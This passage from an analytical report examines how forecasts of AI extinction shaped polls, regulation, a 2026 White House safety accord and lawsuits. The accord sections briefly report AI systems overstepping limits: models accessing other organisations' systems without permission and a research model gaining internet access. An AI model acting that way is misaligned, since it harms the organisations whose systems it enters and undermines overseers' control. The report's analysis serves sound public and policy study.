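| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' decline comes from two people, so it means little. But the overall pattern fits earlier evidence. Field's written warnings barely changed AI experts' views, and eight weeks of argument barely changed those of the sceptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Messages about doom seem to have the most effect on people who have not heard them before.

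Attendees also became more confident in their answers. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence grew most among people who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt greater clarity, but it could also reflect growing overconfidence. An hour's discussion of one book is not enough to justify certainty about superintelligence, though some of the newcomers may have been underconfident at the start.

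Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In other surveys, 70% of American voters (2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement. This audience was therefore unusual, and people who would never attend such a talk might react quite differently to it.

The study also had no control group. Some attendees may have raised their estimates because they felt they should agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, who gave the talk, was also an author of the study. The results are good evidence that a talk can change newcomers' stated estimates in the short term, but the second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

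The study cannot show whether Soares's near certainty helped to persuade people. A speaker who made the same arguments but put the risk at 10% might have persuaded them just as much. Researchers could test this by giving randomly assigned groups the same text with different conclusions, such as "10%", "99%" and no number, and measuring their beliefs and their trust in the writer.

### Warnings and support for regulation

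Campaigners who publicise the risk of extinction often hope to win support for regulation, but they may not need to frighten people to get it. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the political message-testing consultancy Engagious, reports that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on AI chips.

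Engagious had less success persuading people to worry. It argued that they should be concerned because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Liberals may already have been more worried, so the test does not show that the argument changed their minds.

The messengers may have been part of the problem. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many people apparently think these leaders are sincere about the danger but do not trust them in general.

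Quinnipiac's figures also support Engagious's finding about policy. 73% of Americans were concerned that AI threatens human survival, while 86% wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. So at least 13% of Americans supported such standards without having that concern.

Support for stricter measures depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico found that 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it. When Quinnipiac offered four options two weeks later, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who backed a pause in Politico's poll probably wanted a slowdown.

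### Distraction from present harms

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that people could care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

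Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran an experiment to test whether stories about existential risk from AI distract people from its current harms. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the stories made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about current harms. If people had a fixed amount of attention for AI, their concern about current harms should have fallen as their concern about catastrophe rose.

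Polls are consistent with this result, though they cannot show cause. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, 84% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% about it ending the human race, so at least 25% were concerned about both. Worry about jobs has also been growing. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). After September's coverage of extinction, 52% told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

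However, an experiment on individuals does not measure what institutions decide. Newspapers have limited space, and governments and charities have limited budgets, so they could neglect present harms without any reader becoming less concerned about them. If a charity moved a grant from research on biased hiring software to research on superintelligence, a survey of the public would not detect it. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also discusses their work, which Hoes and Gilardi's result does not contradict.

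To test whether warnings of extinction displace news about AI's present harms, researchers would have to look at the number of stories about those harms as well as their share of the coverage. Suppose newspapers went from 100 stories about AI a month to 300, while the share about present harms fell from 80% to 50%. The number of stories about present harms would still have risen from 80 to 150. Critics of the warnings could cite the smaller share, while defenders could cite the larger number. Neither figure would show what editors would have published if nobody had mentioned extinction.

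*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the charge, which holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI and so distracts people from its harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, a bigger industry would not necessarily get less scrutiny. The paper accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation. But it questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of existential risk, and it notes that companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

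The evidence is against the critics' claim about individual attention. Their claim about institutions is more plausible, but testing it requires data from budgets and news archives instead of opinion surveys.

### Loss of trust after failed predictions

The "crying wolf" argument is that people who hear repeated warnings of disasters that do not happen will ignore a later, correct warning. How much trust a forecaster *should* lose depends on how confident the forecast was.

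Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an expert's figure is right, and that otherwise the risk is close to zero. If the expert gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain date and no catastrophe happens by then, the listener's confidence in the figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If the expert said 99%, it should fall to about 1%.

Hubinger's estimate has been misreported as having a 2030 deadline. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, people who saw that version may think Hubinger's prediction failed. Forecasters could therefore lose trust because they were misquoted.

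The polls give only indirect evidence about whether years of warnings have made the public stop listening. If they had, concern should have fallen, but YouGov found it steady among conservatives and much higher among liberals than in 2023. This is weak evidence against a large effect so far. The effect could still appear later, because many of the best-known deadlines have not passed yet. Low trust in AI company leaders is not good evidence for the effect, since people have many other reasons to distrust them.

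To measure this more directly, researchers could remind a randomly chosen group of people about earlier failed predictions, such as Ehrlich's famines, and then show everyone the same new warning about AI. They could also vary whether the failed prediction and the new warning came from the same person, to test whether one overconfident forecaster damages trust in the others.

### Fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome. Landymore called the 17% in Politico's poll "quite fatalistic", but a person can be almost certain of a danger without being fatalistic. Yudkowsky, for example, is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, and he campaigns to stop anyone from building it.

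Quinnipiac's results suggest that most people who are very worried have not given up on government action. In its September poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned about human survival, and 14% did not support compulsory safety standards. Even if everyone in that 14% was also very concerned, that leaves 24% of respondents who were very concerned and supported the standards. They make up nearly two-thirds of the very concerned group, and the true share is probably higher.

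Answering a poll takes little effort, though, and people can support a measure that they expect to fail. Fatalism might show more clearly in what they do, such as whether they vote, contact a politician or save for retirement. Voters who expect extinction rank AI barely higher than other voters do. Fatalism could explain this, but it could equally be that they expect extinction in a century or have never thought much about their answer.

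A better test would randomly assign people to receive a warning, the same warning with a realistic account of what could reduce the risk, or neither. If people who received only the warning became less willing to act than those who received neither, the warning would have caused some fatalism. If only those who were also told what could reduce the risk became more willing to act, forecasters would have a practical reason to discuss remedies as well as probabilities.

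### Anxiety and violence

People can tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI without being distressed by it. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll, 60% of respondents said they were more anxious about their finances than a year earlier. But when Yahoo/YouGov asked about the destruction of humanity, it asked only how likely respondents thought it was, not how they felt about it. The 53% who chose "likely" may include people in real distress and people who gave the question no further thought.

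Researchers measuring anxiety would need to give a standard symptom questionnaire to people who had and had not seen a doom message, and repeat it some weeks later. They would also have to look beyond the group's average score, which would barely change if a message badly distressed one reader in a hundred and left the others unaffected. At that rate, a post with 150 million views could still distress a great many people.

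Polls can't measure violence. If one adult in a million were willing to attack someone because of a belief about AI, a poll the size of Politico's would have only about a 0.2% chance of including one. The evidence has to come from individual cases in which a court or careful reporting establishes the motive. Such a case would show that the belief can contribute to violence, but not how often it does or whether the attacker would have acted differently after hearing a less confident forecast.

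## What doom forecasts have done in politics and law

Officials leave a better record of what influenced them than voters do. Anyone can check whether their speeches, laws and agreements cite a forecast of catastrophe. But a government may have decided to act before it heard the warning it quotes, or may have acted out of fear of extinction without mentioning it.

### The open letters and the Bletchley summit

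In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, signed by Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" (Serazio, 2026, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*). No leading laboratory paused, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

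The effect of the one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May is easier to trace. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her State of the Union speech that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it in October, a few days before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Both leaders used it to argue for international work on AI safety, though Sunak added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet. But he had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out, so it cannot have first drawn his attention to the subject.

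The summit's Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. It mentioned the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not mention extinction or give any probability. Britain also set up a government institute to test advanced models. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank that disliked the warnings, wrote in June of that year that the "so-called" existential risks of AI were attracting increasing attention from governments.

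The emphasis on safety didn't last. When governments met in New Delhi in February 2026, their declaration stressed voluntary measures led by industry. At the meeting, the American delegation announced its "rejection of global governance" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight was in California, where State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors. It defined the "critical harms" it was meant to prevent, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

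People worried about extinction pushed for the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. But a legislator who thought extinction impossible could still have voted for it, because the harms it listed were far smaller.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, opposed the bill, complaining that it was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

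Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire outside auditors.

### The turn against "doomers" in 2025

By then the federal government had turned against warnings of catastrophe. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had required companies to share safety test results, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. A few weeks later in Paris, at a successor to the Bletchley summit, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

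David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, went further in August 2025, writing on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the leading models were still about equally good. This was an early verdict, since even in *AI 2027*, AI does not take over its own development until 2027. In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt its competitors.

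In August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The first candidate it targeted was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The group mainly argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down, an objection that does not depend on whether anyone had exaggerated the risk of extinction.

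The campaign against regulation suffered a setback in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many of the ban's opponents were worried about children's safety or the rights of musicians, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators viewed the risk of extinction.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

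The accord text in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) has no reference to extinction or catastrophe. The dangers listed are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the last of these to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

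Forecasts of catastrophe still helped lead to the meeting. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. According to Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, the executives said they feared an existential risk to humanity. Company leaders thus cited catastrophe to support a slowdown, but the agreement they signed 17 days later doesn't include one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", while Amodei called the agreement "a start".

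Politicians also had ordinary electoral reasons to act. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that midterm elections were five weeks away and that the spread of data centres had become a problem for Republicans. In a poll that month, 73% of Americans said they worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

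The accord has since produced some activity. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

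### Two lawsuits and a call from the United Nations

Amodei's essay also led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the company that includes xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They argue that competition would have produced better AI sooner, so customers would get less for their money if rivals agreed to hold back (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the coordination began by July, when senior employees of several companies signed a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

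The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to show that the leaders made an agreement, because American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of one. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety.

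The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if for-profit companies control safety through private agreements. The companies' leaders and the lawyer suing them can cite the same danger for opposite purposes because predicting a catastrophe does not establish what would prevent it.

A second lawsuit uses the leaders' warnings more directly. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a report in Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. These statements are good evidence that the leaders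 knew of a possible danger, but much weaker evidence of how large it is, for the same reasons that apply to Hubinger's estimate.

One suit seeks to punish the companies for agreeing to slow down, while the other would stop them from going ahead. A company could avoid both complaints by slowing down alone, but the signatories of the July statement said competitive pressure prevents that. Both suits also give executives a reason to stop talking about catastrophe in public, because plaintiffs may quote what they say. If executives do stop, the public will know less about what they believe, but nobody has shown that this is happening.

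On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). "AI risks" can cover anything from fraud to extinction, so we can't tell from the proposal how much weight he gives to doom forecasts. The proposal also faces strong opposition. In October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had refused to cooperate with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

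### Whether warnings put safety on the agenda

The most favourable account of these events is that people who warned of catastrophe got governments to take AI safety seriously. Good evidence for this would be an official who cited the warnings and then did something they would not otherwise have done. Officials' private papers would be stronger evidence than their public speeches, which may give reasons chosen after the decision.

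The evidence that doom forecasts influenced politics is strongest for 2023. AI had not yet caused a large accident, so officials had little to go on except warnings. Two leaders quoted the extinction statement, and one of them held a safety summit within six months. ChatGPT's sudden popularity might have led to a summit anyway, but without the warnings that summit would probably have focused more on jobs and misinformation.

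In 2026 the effects of the warnings are much harder to separate from those of the incidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face did not produce an accord, but one came only weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, which suggests the warnings mattered. However, other developments could each explain the accord's timing. Further incidents came to light during the same weeks, OpenAI paused training on 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access, and the election was getting closer.

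The accord's wording also suggests that people worried about catastrophe influenced it. Its instruction to monitor the "alignment" of models uses a term that spread largely through their work, and some of them had been recommending outside audits for years. In September 2026, their warnings may have mattered less than their proposals, which were ready when politicians suddenly needed something to sign. Early drafts of the accord would show who suggested which clause, but the White House has not published any.

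### Whether warnings fed a race

The warnings may have made AI companies look important and encouraged governments to compete for what they were building. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said AI was about to become enormously powerful gave the companies "essentially free publicity". He also thinks they helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival.

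Marcus's main example is a dispute between Amodei and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon. Amodei would not let the military use his company's AI for mass surveillance, or for autonomous drones without a human in control. Hegseth then gave OpenAI a contract on terms that Marcus considers weak. Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of hype about AI. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks those who warned about uncontrollable machines never considered what officials would do when told that AI was "the hinge of history".

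This is a guess about Hegseth's motives. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon wanted a useful tool on its own terms. Marcus's broader argument also assumes that the warnings oversold AI. In 2025 he thought it "beggars belief" that the technology's main weaknesses would disappear within two or three years, but AI has since progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Officials could have concluded that AI was strategically important by watching what it did, without hearing anything about extinction.

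The officials who talk most about an AI race also tend to reject the warnings. Sacks wanted to clear away regulation so that America could win, and he called the warnings wrong. He might have believed the pessimists about AI's power while ignoring what they said about its danger, as Marcus fears. Showing this would require evidence that officials took their view of AI's importance from people predicting doom and not from the companies or the military.

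The founding of the companies themselves is better evidence for this account. In a May 2015 email made public through a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing Yudkowsky, but he was in a position to know. In this case, fear of powerful AI seems to have added a major competitor to the race to build it.

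Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, shares Andrew Ng's view that talk of danger makes the technology look valuable, but he adds that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece in Capital Brief, quotes a joke Altman made in 2015, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

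If predicting doom helps sell AI, investment or sales should rise after prominent warnings. Lennard reports that AI shares instead fell in the days around the September warnings, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence. Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, so companies seem to prefer advertising AI's convenience to advertising its dangers.

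According to Basu, Anthropic's share prospectus both laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the warning is poor evidence of salesmanship, because American companies must tell investors about serious risks and can be sued if they leave one out.

Lennard repeats the charge that talk of existential risk distracts from known harms. She adds that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The accord partly supports her, since its four layers of control do not cover electricity, jobs or surveillance. But data centres remained a political issue. Reporters asked Trump about them on the day he signed, and he promised that technology companies would make "massive contributions" to the communities near them.

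### Whether exaggeration discredited moderate rules

A third account is that extreme warnings made even modest AI regulation look hysterical. Opponents did attack the warnings, which supports this account. Lofgren complained about the focus on existential risk, Sacks called Anthropic's policy work fear-mongering, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". James Broughel, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, told policymakers to avoid "Pascal's mugging", or giving in to a threat because it is huge, however unlikely.

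But the opponents might have fought the same rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction. They may have already made up their minds and used "doomer" as a convenient insult. Regulation costs companies money, and some of their leaders had money to spend on politics. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times. Trump also repealed Biden's fairly moderate order before most of the recent warnings appeared.

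A rough comparison of the two Californian bills suggests that SB 1047 failed more because of its content than because of the fears behind it. Preventing "catastrophic risk" is also the central purpose of SB 53, which passed after Wiener dropped the most burdensome requirements. One pair of bills is weak evidence, however, and the political mood may have changed between them.

The events of 2026 also fit this account poorly. Warnings of extinction had never received so much attention, yet an administration that had mocked them asked companies to hire outside auditors. Its defenders could reply that the administration chose a voluntary agreement because it still regarded binding rules as a doomer project. But Trump's team had other reasons to avoid regulation, so the choice doesn't show whether the account is right.

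In a CSIS essay that called the existential threat "nonsense", James Lewis worried that exaggerated fear would lead to laws that stifle economies and hurt the less well-off most. The United States has passed very little binding law on AI catastrophe, so there has been little chance for that harm to occur there.

Researchers could test the third account by showing legislators or their staff the same bill, telling some that it prevents extinction and some that it prevents hacking, and giving the rest no justification. If support were lowest in the first group, campaigners would know that the extinction argument was losing them votes. No such experiment has settled the question for AI.

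### Which policies depend on a high p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if existential risk is negligible, and the recent proposals can also be sorted by that test.

It is easy to support transparency without believing forecasts of AI catastrophe. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's post, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews advanced models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that the framework "must be public" and praised the administration's efforts to advance AI. Someone who considers extinction impossible could sign that letter because they dislike secret government processes.

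Bans are at the other extreme. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, urged Canadian MPs to "fully arrest" the development of superintelligence, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. *Keep the Future Human* proposes ways to prevent both superintelligence and human-level general AI. It notes that the most powerful systems need enormous, expensive computations, so in one sense it is easy not to build them, but no company or country wants to be the only one that stops. Either ban would give up large benefits, which is hard to justify unless the risk is substantial.

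| Policy | Recent example | Dependence on p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the government's review process | ARI's letter | None |
| Reporting serious incidents | California's SB 53 | Very little, since hacking and accidents are reason enough |
| Outside audits | White House accord | Little, unless auditors can block a release |
| A coordinated slowdown | Amodei's essay | Considerable, though time to adapt to job losses could also justify it |
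| A halt to the most advanced models | Non-profits' lawsuit | High |
| A ban on superintelligence | Leahy's testimony | High, but on the risk *if* someone builds it |

Slowing AI development belongs in the middle because its drawbacks depend on how long the slowdown lasts and who takes part. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% might accept a delay of a few months but oppose one of twenty years. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI.

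The last row depends on a conditional probability, so someone who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence soon may still want a ban, and would give up little by supporting one. Some people favour a ban for reasons other than extinction, such as fear that one company or government would become too powerful.

Even AI policies that people can support without believing in doom can be controversial. A White House proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the proposal could remove incident reporting in California, a policy that even many people sceptical of extinction forecasts could accept.

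How strong a measure should be can depend on p(doom) even when the case for having it does not. The recent break-ins justify hiring an auditor, but they may not justify letting the auditor stop a release worth billions of dollars, a power that someone who fears extinction would want the auditor to have. The accord does not give auditors that power. They report to a committee of the company's own board, and the committee must make sure the company fixes whatever the auditors find.
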